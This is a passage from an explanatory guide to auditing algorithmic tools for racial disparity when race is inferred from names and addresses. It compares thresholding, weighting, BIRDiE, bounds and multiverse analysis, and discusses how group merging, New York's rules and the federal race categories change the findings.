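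Each labeled group now includes both Black and White people. The rate for people labeled Black is 0.75 × 38% + 0.25 × 48% = 40.5%, and the rate for people labeled White is 0.92 × 48% + 0.08 × 38% = 47.2%. The auditor sees a gap of 6.7 points and a ratio of 0.86, which passes.

In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (a + b − 1), where a and b are the shares of correct labels in the two labeled groups. Here the multiplier is 0.75 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.67. For BIFSG's labels of the North Carolina voters in the previous section, the two shares were 74% and 86%.

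An auditor who knows both shares can reverse the shrinkage by dividing 6.7 by 0.67. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) proposed a related adjustment for audits of online advertising. In these audits, researchers run a pair of ads and check whether the platform shows one disproportionately to a particular group. Imana and colleagues found that errors in the inferred attributes can cause an audit to miss a real skew, and that adjusting for the expected error makes the audit more sensitive.

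Dividing by 0.67 gives the right answer only if the mistakes in inferred race are unrelated to the outcome. They are often related to it when race is inferred partly from an address.

### Errors linked to income and place

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two neighborhoods of 100 loan applicants each. In the high-income neighborhood, 70 applicants belong to the advantaged group (called White here) and 30 to the disadvantaged group (called Black). In the low-income neighborhood, the numbers are reversed. The auditor knows only where applicants live, so a probability cutoff of 0.5 labels everyone in the high-income neighborhood White and everyone in the low-income one Black.

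The table shows the result under four lending policies. Chen and colleagues supplied the first two, and the other two use the same neighborhoods with different approval rates.

| Lending policy | Approved in high-income area (White, Black) | Approved in low-income area (White, Black) | True gap | Gap with cutoff | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighborhood matters | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
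| Black applicants do better than their White neighbors | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| White applicants do better than their Black neighbors | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| The same, but the neighborhood doesn't matter | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

Under the first policy, the lender approves everyone in the high-income area and nobody in the other. The true approval rates are 70% for White applicants and 30% for Black applicants. The cutoff produces estimates of 100% and 0%, because the only Black applicants the lender approved are the 30 mislabeled as White, and the only White applicants it rejected are the 30 mislabeled as Black.

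Weighting gets this policy right because neighbors fare the same whatever their race. More generally, the error in the weighted rate for a group is

weighted rate − true rate = −(average covariance between membership and outcome) / (group's share of applicants)

The auditor would have to calculate the covariance among people with the same name and address information, then average it over everyone. For the last policy in the table, the covariance for White applicants in either neighborhood is 0.7 × 0.3 × (60% − 40%), or 0.042. Half of all applicants are White, so the weighted White rate is too low by 0.042 / 0.5, or 8.4 points, which makes it 51.6% instead of 60%. The Black rate is too high by the same amount.

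Weighting therefore understates the gap between White and Black people if White people fare better than Black people with the same names and addresses, and overstates it if Black people fare better.

The error of a thresholded estimator also depends on how outcomes differ between places. A strong link between an area's racial mix and its residents' outcomes enlarges the measured gap, while better outcomes for White residents than for their Black neighbors reduce it. Under the third policy, the link to racial mix is stronger, so thresholding exaggerates the gap and weighting shrinks it.

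Chen and colleagues found that pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public data includes each applicant's reported race but no names, so they inferred race from the census tract alone. Cutoffs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 all exaggerated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than Black or Hispanic applicants. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, the cutoffs could overstate or understate the gap, and weighting understated it only slightly.

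Higher cutoffs exaggerated the disparity more. A cutoff of 0.9 left 63% of applicants unlabeled, compared with 6.5% at 0.5, and the Black applicants who remained lived in heavily Black tracts with low approval rates. The error at 0.5 was smaller because two larger errors partly canceled out. Chen and colleagues warn that they may not cancel in other data, so 0.5 isn't a safe choice. Without the true labels, an auditor can't tell which cutoff comes closest to the actual disparity.

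### Regressions with inferred race

Lenders and insurers usually want to know whether a racial gap remains after they account for legitimate differences between customers. They run a regression, which estimates the difference between groups while holding other factors constant, and treat each customer's inferred race as their actual race. Xin and colleagues tested how this affects the estimates.

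The study took voters in the 100 North Carolina ZIP codes with the most voters and assigned each one a car insurance premium from a price-comparison website. This premium was the average monthly price in the voter's ZIP code for their age group and gender, quoted for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The study then compared each racial group's premiums with those of White voters, first using reported race and then using the most likely race according to BIFSG. The regressions in the last two columns control for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment.

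| Extra monthly premium compared with White voters | Reported race | Mislabeling alone | Inferred race | Reported race, with controls | Inferred race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 | $1.74 | $2.27 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 | $1.08 | $1.14 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 | $1.18 | $1.18 |
| Others | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 | $1.34 | $1.39 |

For the "mislabeling alone" column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's reported race and then compared the inferred groups. This isolates the effect of the mixing described above, which shrinks every gap. The gap for Black voters falls by about a third, mostly because many of the people BIFSG labels Black are White and many of those it labels White are Black.

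With the actual premiums, inferred race gives a gap of $3.42 for Black voters, 29% larger than the true one. The gap is still 31% too large when the controls are included. For Asian and Hispanic voters, inferred race understates the raw gap, but with the controls its estimate comes close to the true one.

The way the researchers built the premiums explains much of this. Black and White voters of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code have identical premiums, so racial differences in premiums can come only from where people live, their age and their gender. This resembles the first policy in the table of neighborhoods, under which a cutoff exaggerates the gap most.

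BIFSG's errors also varied by location. BIFSG undercounted Black voters by an average of 541 per ZIP code, but its count rose by about 1,224 for every 1,000 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the number expected from the statewide mix. (The paper's formula gives this error the opposite sign, but its published totals fit only this reading.) Areas with many Black voters and high premiums therefore had too much influence on the estimate for people labeled Black.

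Xin and colleagues also proved that mislabeling must reduce the overall variation between groups if the errors balance, for example if as many White people are labeled Black as Black people are labeled White. Their data met this condition only roughly, since BIFSG labeled 140,072 Black voters White and 82,036 White voters Black. The proof also covers only the mixing of groups, not the link between errors and premiums that enlarged the gap here.

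These premiums depend only on a person's ZIP code, age and gender, so a weighted estimate would probably have been more accurate. A tool that treats neighbors differently would produce a different balance of errors, so an auditor shouldn't use the 29% as a correction factor for hiring or lending.

### Why loan studies disagree

The lenders' association AFSA used a study by Baines and Courchane (2014) against the CFPB. That study and Zhang (2018) both compared inferred race with reported race in mortgage data and found that inferred race tends to overstate disparities. Greenwald and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in small-business lending. According to Chalavadi and colleagues, errors in BISG understated approval gaps there by as much as 43%.

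Chen and colleagues' analysis offers a plausible explanation for the mortgage results. Zhang, like Baines and Courchane, assigned each person to a single group, and mortgage approval is closely linked to neighborhood income. In small-business lending, the owner's neighborhood may matter less to the lender than the business itself. If so, mislabeling would mostly mix the groups and shrink the measured gap.

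The studies also use different benchmarks for race. Greenwald and colleagues judged it from images, whereas the mortgage studies had the applicants' own answers. The direction of the error varies even within mortgage lending. Xin and colleagues note that Voicu found understated disparities there too, depending on how the regression used the race probabilities.

Voter records show how a thresholded estimator can understate a gap when neighbors differ sharply. McCartan and colleagues took a million North Carolina voters who had reported their race and compared the share of each group registered as Democrats. The true gap between Black and White voters was 54.6 percentage points. Thresholding, which assigns everyone to their most likely group, gave 32.5 points, and weighting gave 24.1. Black and White voters on the same street often register with different parties, so this case resembles the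 last policy in the table of neighborhoods more than the first.

A lender therefore can't dismiss a finding just by saying that BISG overstates disparities, and an auditor who measures a small gap can't assume the true gap is at least that large. Both would need evidence on how closely the outcome is correlated with where people live and how much it differs between neighbors of different races.

### Bounds from names and addresses

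An auditor who doesn't want to make further assumptions can calculate the full range of disparities that fit the records. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) derives the narrowest possible bounds on this range. They are tighter than bounds that let every applicant of unknown race belong to any group, because they use the information about race in names and addresses.

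In the invented case, 200 applicants have a 0.6 probability of being Black, so about 120 are Black and 80 are White. The tool recommended 88 of the 200. The number of Black applicants among those 88 could be as low as about eight, if the tool recommended all the White applicants, or as high as 88, if it recommended none of them. The same reasoning applies to each row.

| Applicants | Black | Recommended | Fewest Black applicants recommended | Most Black applicants recommended |
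|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 200 | 120 | 88 | 8 | 88 |
| 700 | 35 | 357 | 0 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 245 | 485 | 38 | 163 |

If the tool recommended 38 of the 245 Black applicants, it recommended 447 of the 755 White ones, and the ratio is 0.26. If it recommended 163 of the Black applicants, the ratio is 1.56. Any number of Black applicants from 38 to 163 is consistent with the records.

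Data on more applicants wouldn't narrow this range. Kallus and colleagues proved that even unlimited data can't determine the gap unless, for almost everyone, the available information perfectly predicts either race or the outcome. They conclude that any single estimate depends on an added assumption, whether or not the auditor states it.

The bounds were tested on a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, with race inferred from county, income or both. The true gaps were always inside the bounds, but so was zero, so the bounds couldn't show which group lenders had favored. Adding income to county barely helped. Surnames would probably have narrowed the bounds somewhat, but the public data didn't include them.

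Better information about race can narrow the bounds enough to show the direction of a disparity. Kallus and colleagues also examined a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, using the records of 4,891 patients. They inferred race from genetic variants that are closely linked to both race and the right dose. Among patients who needed a high dose, the bounds showed that the formula recommended one less often for Asian patients than for the rest. The direction of the difference between Black and White patients remained unclear, even after the researchers added data on the patients' other medications.

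### Using surnames to correct the estimate

McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), gives a single answer by assuming that surname has no further connection with the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. Under this assumption, a White applicant named Smith would be as likely to get a recommendation as a White neighbor named Thomas. But race itself can affect the outcome in any way.

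Suppose all 1,000 applicants live in one area and their probabilities differ only because of their surnames. Let b and w be the tool's recommendation rates for Black and White applicants. BIRDiE's assumption makes these rates the same in every row, so the top and bottom rows give two equations:

0.90b + 0.10w = 0.40

0.05b + 0.95w = 0.51

The solution is b = 38.7% and w = 51.6%. At these rates, the tool would have recommended 43.9% of applicants in the middle row, and it actually recommended 44%. A least-squares fit to all three rows gives 38.8% and 51.6%, for an impact ratio of 0.75. The tool now fails the four-fifths rule, and by a wider margin than with the cutoff of 0.8.

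The close fit doesn't prove that 0.75 is right. Weighting instead assumes that Black and White applicants in the same row have the same recommendation rate, and this assumption fits the records perfectly but gives 0.87. The auditor has to use knowledge of how the tool works to choose between the assumptions.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the 12.9-point gap runs from about 3 to 23 points, wider than it would be if the auditor knew everyone's race.

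Least squares can also produce impossible results, such as a rate below zero. BIRDiE avoids this with a statistical model. It estimates each racial group's outcome rates from the current probabilities, uses those rates to update each person's racial probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. In the invented case, an applicant who starts with a 60% probability of being Black ends at about 53% if the tool recommended them and 65% if it didn't. Weighting by these updated probabilities gives the corrected estimate.

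In the North Carolina test, the true gap in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5, while ordinary weighting estimated it at 24.1. More precise addresses made little difference, and calibration mattered more. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the people given a 60% probability of being Black are Black. McCartan and colleagues therefore advise auditors to check calibration before trying to label more individuals correctly. They also warn that adding first names may make the estimates worse, because parents' choices can reflect income and education as well as race.

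Surnames can break the assumption in two ways. A tool that uses names might penalize some surnames directly. Surnames can also distinguish groups within a broad racial category. Gupta and Nguyen, for example, both suggest "Asian" but are associated with communities that have different incomes and histories. McCartan and colleagues checked for the second problem by sorting surnames into nine groups by origin. Party registration was still slightly related to surname group after they accounted for race and location, but adding the groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by only one percentage point on average and 3.6 points at most.

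*ℓBISG* (2026) also says that BIRDiE's assumption is often more credible than the one behind weighting. Its method replaces the census table of surnames with lists of names typical of each group, which could help where no such table exists. The paper tests the method on voters in Florida and North Carolina and on religious sects in Lebanon.

### A range for tax audits

Weighting and the surname regression can also serve as the two ends of a range. Two conditions are enough for the true gap in the invented case to lie between their estimates:

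- Among people with the same probability of being Black, the tool recommends Black applicants no more often than White ones. Weighting then gives a gap that is too small or exactly right.
- Among people of the same race, the tool recommends those with a higher probability of being Black no more often than the others. The regression then gives a gap that is too large or exactly right.

Both are plausible if, for instance, the tool disadvantages Black applicants and also favors people from affluent, mostly White areas. The ratio would then be between 0.75 and 0.87, before allowing for chance. The auditor still couldn't say whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule, but could say that it recommends Black applicants less often, which they couldn't conclude from the assumption-free bounds.

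The best-known use of such a range concerns tax audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which doesn't record taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it selects returns without knowing race. The ratio is so large partly because audits are rare. An earlier version of the study put the difference between 0.81 and 1.24 percentage points, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*.

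For an outcome that rare, bounds without assumptions would reveal very little, because nearly every audited taxpayer could be of either race. A range as narrow as 2.9 to 4.7 requires assumptions about how names, places and audits are related. But its lower end is far enough above 1 that small violations of those assumptions probably wouldn't reverse the conclusion.

### Matching the method to the data

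An auditor mainly needs to know what information the tool used. Weighting is unbiased if the tool used only information that also went into the race probabilities, because two people with the same information get the same result whatever their race. Chen and colleagues and McCartan and colleagues both make this point about algorithms. A hiring tool audited with ordinary BISG seldom meets this condition, since the tool uses a résumé and BISG uses only a name and an address. Résumés can differ by race among people with the same surname on the same street. To meet the condition, the auditor would have to build race probabilities from the résumés too.

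| Situation | Suitable method | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the tool used is also in the race probabilities | Weighting | The probabilities are accurate |
| The tool never saw surnames, and there are many records | BIRDiE | Within a race and area, surname is unrelated to the outcome |
| The auditor knows how neighbors of different races fare, but only roughly | A range from weighting to regression | Both conditions on the direction of the errors hold |
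| The available information predicts race very well, or the parties accept no assumptions | Bounds | The probabilities are accurate |
| The auditor knows how often the labels are wrong | Dividing by (a + b − 1) | Wrong labels are unrelated to the outcome |

The table leaves out cutoffs because no common situation makes them reliable. An auditor who has to use one, for example to match an earlier audit, should report the results for several cutoffs and how many people each one drops.

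BIRDiE suits a résumé screener better than weighting does if the employer removes names before the tool receives the applications. If the tool receives names, the auditor can test the tool separately by submitting the same résumés under different surnames. If the recommendations change, BIRDiE's assumption is false for that tool.

Reported race data for some applicants is more useful than any of these arguments. In the first invented tool's data, 1,500 applicants answered the question about race, and the impact ratio for Black applicants among them was 0.84. The auditor can set those answers aside, infer race from names and addresses, and see which method comes closest to 0.84. If weighting gave 0.92 and BIRDiE gave 0.85, the auditor would have good reason to use BIRDiE for the 500 who skipped the question, unless there is reason to think that names and addresses relate differently to the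 tool's recommendations in that group.

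## Merging and dropping demographic groups

Even when every applicant's race is known, an auditor has to decide which groups to compare. The invented tool's records have five racial groups, and the auditor can report on all five, leave out the smallest, or merge some. The table shows common choices applied to the 1,500 applicants who stated their race.

| Groups compared | Lowest impact ratio | z for that comparison |
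|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.60 (American Indian or Alaska Native) | 1.77 |
| Only groups above 2%, or only White and Black | 0.84 (Black) | 2.37 |
| White and non-White | 0.87 (non-White) | 2.60 |
| Black and everyone else | 0.87 (Black) | 1.89 |

Only the first choice gives a ratio below 0.8. The tool recommended 303 of the 700 non-White applicants, or 43.3%, which is 0.87 times the White rate. Because the merged group is large, this smaller gap is the most statistically significant in the table. Comparing Black applicants with everyone else gives the same ratio, but the gap is not significant. "Everyone else" includes Asian and Hispanic applicants, whom the tool recommended less often than White applicants. An auditor who chose this comparison could report that the tool passed both tests.

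### The 2% rule

New York's 2% rule allows an evaluator to omit the invented tool's only failing ratio from the published summary and report only the size and selection rate for that group.

The rule's 2% threshold is a share of the data, but the reliability of a group's rate depends on how many people are in the group. Two percent of the 4.2 million pymetrics applications is about 84,000, far more than an auditor needs for a precise rate. In a small audit, a group of only a few people can exceed 2%. One of the two model audits in DCWP's rule covers 168 people, and its four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of them. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties their group with Hispanic men for the highest rate, so these four people help set the rate that all other groups are compared with.

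The other model audit has one ratio below 0.8. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, giving them a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. DCWP included the ratio, but an auditor could have omitted it because these women make up 0.7% of the data.

The rule tends to exclude the same groups. In the 2020 census, 1.1% of people gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, and 0.2% gave Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. An employer whose applicants had the same racial makeup as the country could omit both groups' ratios every year.

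Suppose 100 employers use the invented tool, and at each one it recommends 6 of 20 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. Each employer is allowed to omit the ratio, and none has enough data to interpret it. Together they have 2,000 such applicants, enough to estimate the 30% rate to within about two percentage points. A researcher could combine the published group sizes and rates, though pooling different jobs creates other problems.

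### Gaps within broad categories

A merged group's rate is an average weighted by size, so its smallest subgroups barely affect it. If the invented tool had rejected all 20 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants, the non-White rate would still be 0.85 times the White rate. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the tool had recommended 60% of Asian applicants instead of 45%, the non-White rate would be 0.97 times the White rate, but the Black rate would be 0.70 times the Asian rate.

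The official categories are merged groups too. US health records often list both Indian and Chinese patients as Asian. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) tested whether these broad categories hide differences in how well risk scores work for different patients. They evaluated five scores across 26 finer groups, using records of 418,000 emergency department visits. According to Medical Xpress (2023), performance often varied more within a broad category than between broad categories.

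Chance produces some of that variation, because finer groups are smaller and their figures are less precise. But the groups averaged about 16,000 visits each, so chance is a less convincing explanation here than it would be in a typical hiring audit.

A hiring audit can miss the same kind of gap. Suppose half of the 240 Asian applicants are Indian and half are Chinese, and the tool recommends 66 from one group and 42 from the other. The tool still recommends Asian applicants overall at 0.90 times the White rate, but it recommends the group with 42 recommendations at only 0.70 times the White rate.

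### How fairness researchers group people

In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined how 142 publications on algorithmic fairness used 36 datasets. Many publications used several datasets, which gave 280 pairings of a publication with a dataset.

Sixty-nine of the publications used the COMPAS data, which has six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Ten gave too little information to reconstruct how they had handled race. The other 59 processed it in eight different ways:

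- 38 discarded some groups.
- 20 merged groups.
- One kept the full data, and was the only one with separate Asian and Native American groups.

In 53 of the 59, only two groups remained, most often African-American and Caucasian. Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers do this partly because methods for reducing bias are easier to develop and compare with two groups.

A second case study tested whether such choices affect which model looks fairest. The Bank Marketing dataset describes a Portuguese bank's sales calls, and the task is to predict which clients will open a term deposit. Nine articles used it with seven combinations of dataset version, protected attribute (age, job or marital status) and age grouping. They split age into two groups in three ways, one of which compares people aged 25 to 59 with everyone younger or older.

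Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them by performance and by fairness. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, and fairness with the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate. The performance rankings were similar across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means an identical order. The fairness rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04. In one run, the second-fairest model under one combination was the second least fair under another. Fairness rankings were also unstable for algorithms designed to reduce bias.

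This contrast comes partly from the test's design. The models predict the same outcome in every combination, so similar F1 rankings are unsurprising. But some combinations measure gaps by age and others by job or marital status, and a model that treats age groups alike may still treat single and married clients differently. The 0.04 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of moving an age cutoff. Still, readers learn very little from an article that names the fairest model "on the Bank data" without describing these choices.

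Such gaps in documentation are common. Of the 262 cases that involved prediction, 16% gave too little information to reconstruct the outcome being predicted, and 9% too little to reconstruct the protected attributes. For the input features, 37% gave too little information and another 13% left readers to guess. Only 39% of the 280 cases had source code. Good documentation can also expose errors. Of 22 publications that used the German Credit dataset, 10 reported taking people's sex from a column that doesn't reveal it.

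None of the 36 datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health, but no publication used either as a protected attribute.

The publications date from 2021 or earlier, and because they are academic, they don't show how commercial auditors work. Simson and colleagues found much the same practices in papers from 2023, except that many researchers had adopted the census datasets that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult.

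Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, then assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with standard code for processing them. They compared seven methods for reducing bias across 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute and found none consistently best. To suit all seven methods, they merged people into a majority and a minority group, a practice the 2024 paper had criticized. Users of FairGround can keep the original groups instead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that most studies have tested one dataset at a time, usually COMPAS, Adult or German Credit.

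### Multiracial applicants and age cutoffs

If a form lets people choose more than one race, the auditor has to decide where to count those who do. Suppose 80 of the 300 Black applicants also ticked "White", and the tool recommended 40 of those 80. Counting all 80 as Black gives the original ratio of 0.84. New York's categories put them in a separate group, "Two or More Races", which leaves 220 Black applicants with 86 recommendations. The ratio for Black applicants then falls to 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule.

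The auditor could also count each person in every group they ticked. This gives 0.84 again, but the groups now overlap, so the ordinary z-test no longer applies.

Age has no natural groups. US federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination, so 40 is an obvious cutoff, but it can hide a disadvantage that begins later. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of 1,000 applicants under 40, 50% of 300 in their forties, 40% of 150 in their fifties and 30% of 50 aged 60 or over. The ratio of the older group's rate to the younger group's is 0.90 with a cutoff of 40, 0.75 with a cutoff of 50, and 0.61 with a cutoff of 60. Reporting the rate for each decade of age would show where the decline begins.

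### Crossing race with sex

New York requires figures for each combination of race and sex because separate tables for race and sex can hide a gap. Suppose half of the invented tool's White applicants and half of its Black applicants are women. The tool recommends 50% of White men, White women and Black men, but only 34% of Black women (51 of 150). The ratio for Black applicants is still 0.84 and the ratio for women across the two races is 0.91, but the ratio for Black women is 0.68. The gap between Black women and White men is highly significant (z = 3.36).

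Crossing attributes creates more and smaller groups, which makes low ratios more likely by chance. Suppose a tool gives each of 700 applicants a 50% chance of a recommendation, and an auditor splits them into equally sized groups. With two groups, the lower ratio will typically be about 0.94. With five, the lowest will typically be about 0.82. With 14, the number of combinations in New York's categories, it will typically be about 0.61.

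Part of the problem is that every group is compared with whichever group happened to be selected most often. Comparing each of the 14 groups with everyone else instead would raise the typical lowest ratio from 0.61 to about 0.75. However, New York's rule requires comparison with the most-selected group. Other comparisons can produce ratios above one, as in some published audits, and can hide a real gap, as the comparison of Black applicants with everyone else did.

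### Changes to the federal race categories

US auditors usually take their categories from the federal government, which has been revising them. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the directive is meant to keep race data comparable across federal datasets.

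The 1997 version treats Hispanic ethnicity separately from race and counts people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. OMB (2024) combined race and ethnicity into a single question, encouraged people to select every answer that applies, and added a Middle Eastern or North African category.

The new category could also change an audit's findings about other groups. Suppose 60 of the 800 White applicants would choose it, and the tool recommended 21 of those 60 (35%). The recommendation rate for the remaining White applicants rises to 51.2%. The new group has a ratio of 0.68, and the ratio for Black applicants falls from 0.84 to 0.82.

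The revision is officially still in effect, but its future is uncertain. Agencies had until March 2029 to comply, and OMB extended the deadline by six months. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that Trump administration officials were considering not using the new categories. OMB (2026) later gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. In May 2026, the Census Bureau abandoned its plan to use the new categories in the American Community Survey and returned to the 1997 ones, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

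In September, the administration proposed to stop asking about race in the census, as Wang (2026) reported in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*. That would eventually leave BISG without current census figures on the racial makeup of small areas.

Employers also have less reason to use standard categories now that the EEOC has voted to abolish the EEO-1 report. The proposal would also end the record-keeping duties tied to the report, according to Reed Smith's *What's new in U.S. employment reporting requirements*. An auditor who pools records from several employers may find that their forms used different categories. Someone who chose "Middle Eastern or North African" on one form might be recorded as "White" on another. Survey researchers call the conversion between old and new categories bridging, and AAPOR's *Understanding the New OMB Race and Ethnicity Standards*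 (2025), a guide from the pollsters' association, suggests ways to do it.

### Good reasons to merge

Merging can protect privacy. If only one American Indian woman applied for a job and the published rate for her group is 0%, anyone who knows she applied can tell that the tool rejected her. New York's rule sets no minimum group size for publishing a rate, so this could happen there.

Legal categories can also justify merging. An auditor who puts Indian and Chinese applicants in one group is following New York's rule, which makes the result comparable with other audits. The rule doesn't justify a single "non-White" group, since it requires figures for each category.

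Small groups also produce very uncertain rates. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain. If an auditor could repeat the audit many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For small groups, a suitable formula is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed selection rate, n is the number of applicants and z is 1.96. For 6 recommendations out of 20, the interval runs from 15% to 52%. Dividing by the White rate of 50% gives impact ratios from 0.29 to 1.04, so the data are consistent with a severe disadvantage or none. Reporting only the impact ratio of 0.60 would suggest much more certainty than the auditor has.

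The same objection applies, less strongly, to the larger groups. The interval for the 300 Black applicants runs from 37% to 48%, which corresponds to ratios from 0.73 to 0.95. Their observed ratio of 0.84 passes the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio could easily be below 0.8.

### Reporting intervals and combining years

An auditor can publish each group's rate with its interval instead of merging or dropping small groups. Simson and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty in this way. Publishing the intervals keeps every group visible, but it often leaves the audit without a verdict, and readers may mistake an interval that includes 1.00 for proof that the tool is fair. The practice also doesn't protect privacy.

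Combining several years of data narrows the interval. Suppose the 2,000 applications cover one year, and the tool recommends 6 of 20 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants every year. With two years of data, the interval for their ratio is 0.36 to 0.91, and the gap with White applicants is statistically significant. It takes five years of data for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

Five years is a long time for applicants to wait for a finding, and the vendor may have replaced the model in the meantime. The auditor should at least check whether the larger groups' rates changed over the period, because a change would be a reason not to combine the years.

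### Multilevel models

A multilevel model offers a compromise between merging groups and treating each one separately. It pulls each group's rate toward the overall average, and it pulls small groups furthest because their own data are least reliable. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. In a simple version,

estimated rate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = τ² / [τ² + p(1 − p)/n]

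Here p is the overall selection rate, n is the group's size and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates. If τ is zero, all groups have the same true rate and the model merges them completely. If τ is very large, the model leaves every group's rate unchanged.

When τ is 10 percentage points, w is 0.97 for the 800 White applicants but 0.45 for the group of 20. The table applies several values of τ to the invented data, whose overall rate is 46.9%.

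| Assumed τ | Estimated rate for the group of 20 | Ratio for the group of 20 | Ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 30% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 10 points | 39% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 5 points | 44% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 3.5 points | 45% | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The smallest group narrowly fails the four-fifths rule if τ is 10 points and passes easily if it is 5. A standard formula estimates τ at 3.5 points from these data, but five groups are far too few for a reliable estimate. The auditor has replaced a noisy result with one that depends heavily on the assumed value of τ. The model also makes the tool look fairer by pulling every group's rate toward the average. If the tool really recommends only 30% of American Indian or Alaska Native applicants, the model will hide most of the gap.

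Multilevel models work better when they have many units to learn from. A vendor with data on one racial group at hundreds of positions could estimate how much the impact ratio varies between positions, then use that to improve the estimate for a position with only 20 applicants from that group. A model can also pull a small group's estimate toward those of similar groups instead of the overall average. For instance, it could estimate the rate for American Indian women partly from the rates for American Indian men and for other women, though this would miss a disadvantage that affects only American Indian women.

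An auditor who uses a multilevel model should publish the raw counts alongside the model's estimates and show the results for several values of τ. In New York, these estimates could only supplement the required figures, because the city's rule fixes the formula.

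## Repeating the audit under every defensible set of choices

The previous sections mostly changed one choice at a time, and the table collects the results for the invented tool. In the first row, the auditor drops the 500 applicants of unknown race, leaves out groups below 2% and pools both jobs. Each later row changes one decision.

| Choice | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant gap |
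|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (Black and White applicants) | 0.84 | Passes | 2.37 | Yes |
| Keep the group of 20 | 0.60 | Fails | 1.77 | No |
| Merge all non-White groups | 0.87 | Passes | 2.60 | Yes |
| Compare Black applicants with everyone else | 0.87 | Passes | 1.89 | No |
| Analyze job B separately | 0.43 | Fails | 4.99 | Yes |

The rows include every combination of passing or failing the four-fifths rule and having a significant or nonsignificant gap. If an auditor publishes only one row, readers won't know about the others. Even the whole table is incomplete, because the effect of one choice can depend on another.

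Multiverse analysis, which psychologists introduced in 2016, also covers combinations of choices. Their first example was a published study reporting that fertility affected religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships. One of the study's statistically significant results stayed significant in only 7 of 120 reasonable ways of preparing the same data.

### The procedure

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give a step-by-step guide for researchers in any field. Adapted to an audit, the steps are these:

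1. The auditor lists every decision between the raw records and the verdict, with the options for each. Earlier audits and outside experts can suggest options that the auditor would have missed.
2. Before seeing any results, the auditor strikes out each option that would be hard to defend as the only analysis in the report. Counting all 500 unknowns as White would go at this step.
3. The auditor also checks whole combinations. Splitting each race by sex is defensible, and so is using one year of data, but together they might leave five American Indian or Alaska Native women.
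4. The auditor runs every remaining specification and publishes all the results, with the choices behind each one.
5. The auditor works out which choices change the verdict.

Suppose again that the 2,000 applications cover two years, with half in each year and the same selection rates in both. The auditor considers two periods, four groupings and two tests, which makes 16 specifications. The result counts as adverse impact if any ratio is below 0.8 under the ratio test, or if any gap is significant under the z-test.

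| Grouping | Four-fifths rule, both years | Four-fifths rule, second year | z-test, both years | z-test, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups | Found | Found | Found | Not found |
| Groups above 2% | Not found | Not found | Found | Not found |
| White and non-White | Not found | Not found | Found | Not found |
| Black and everyone else | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

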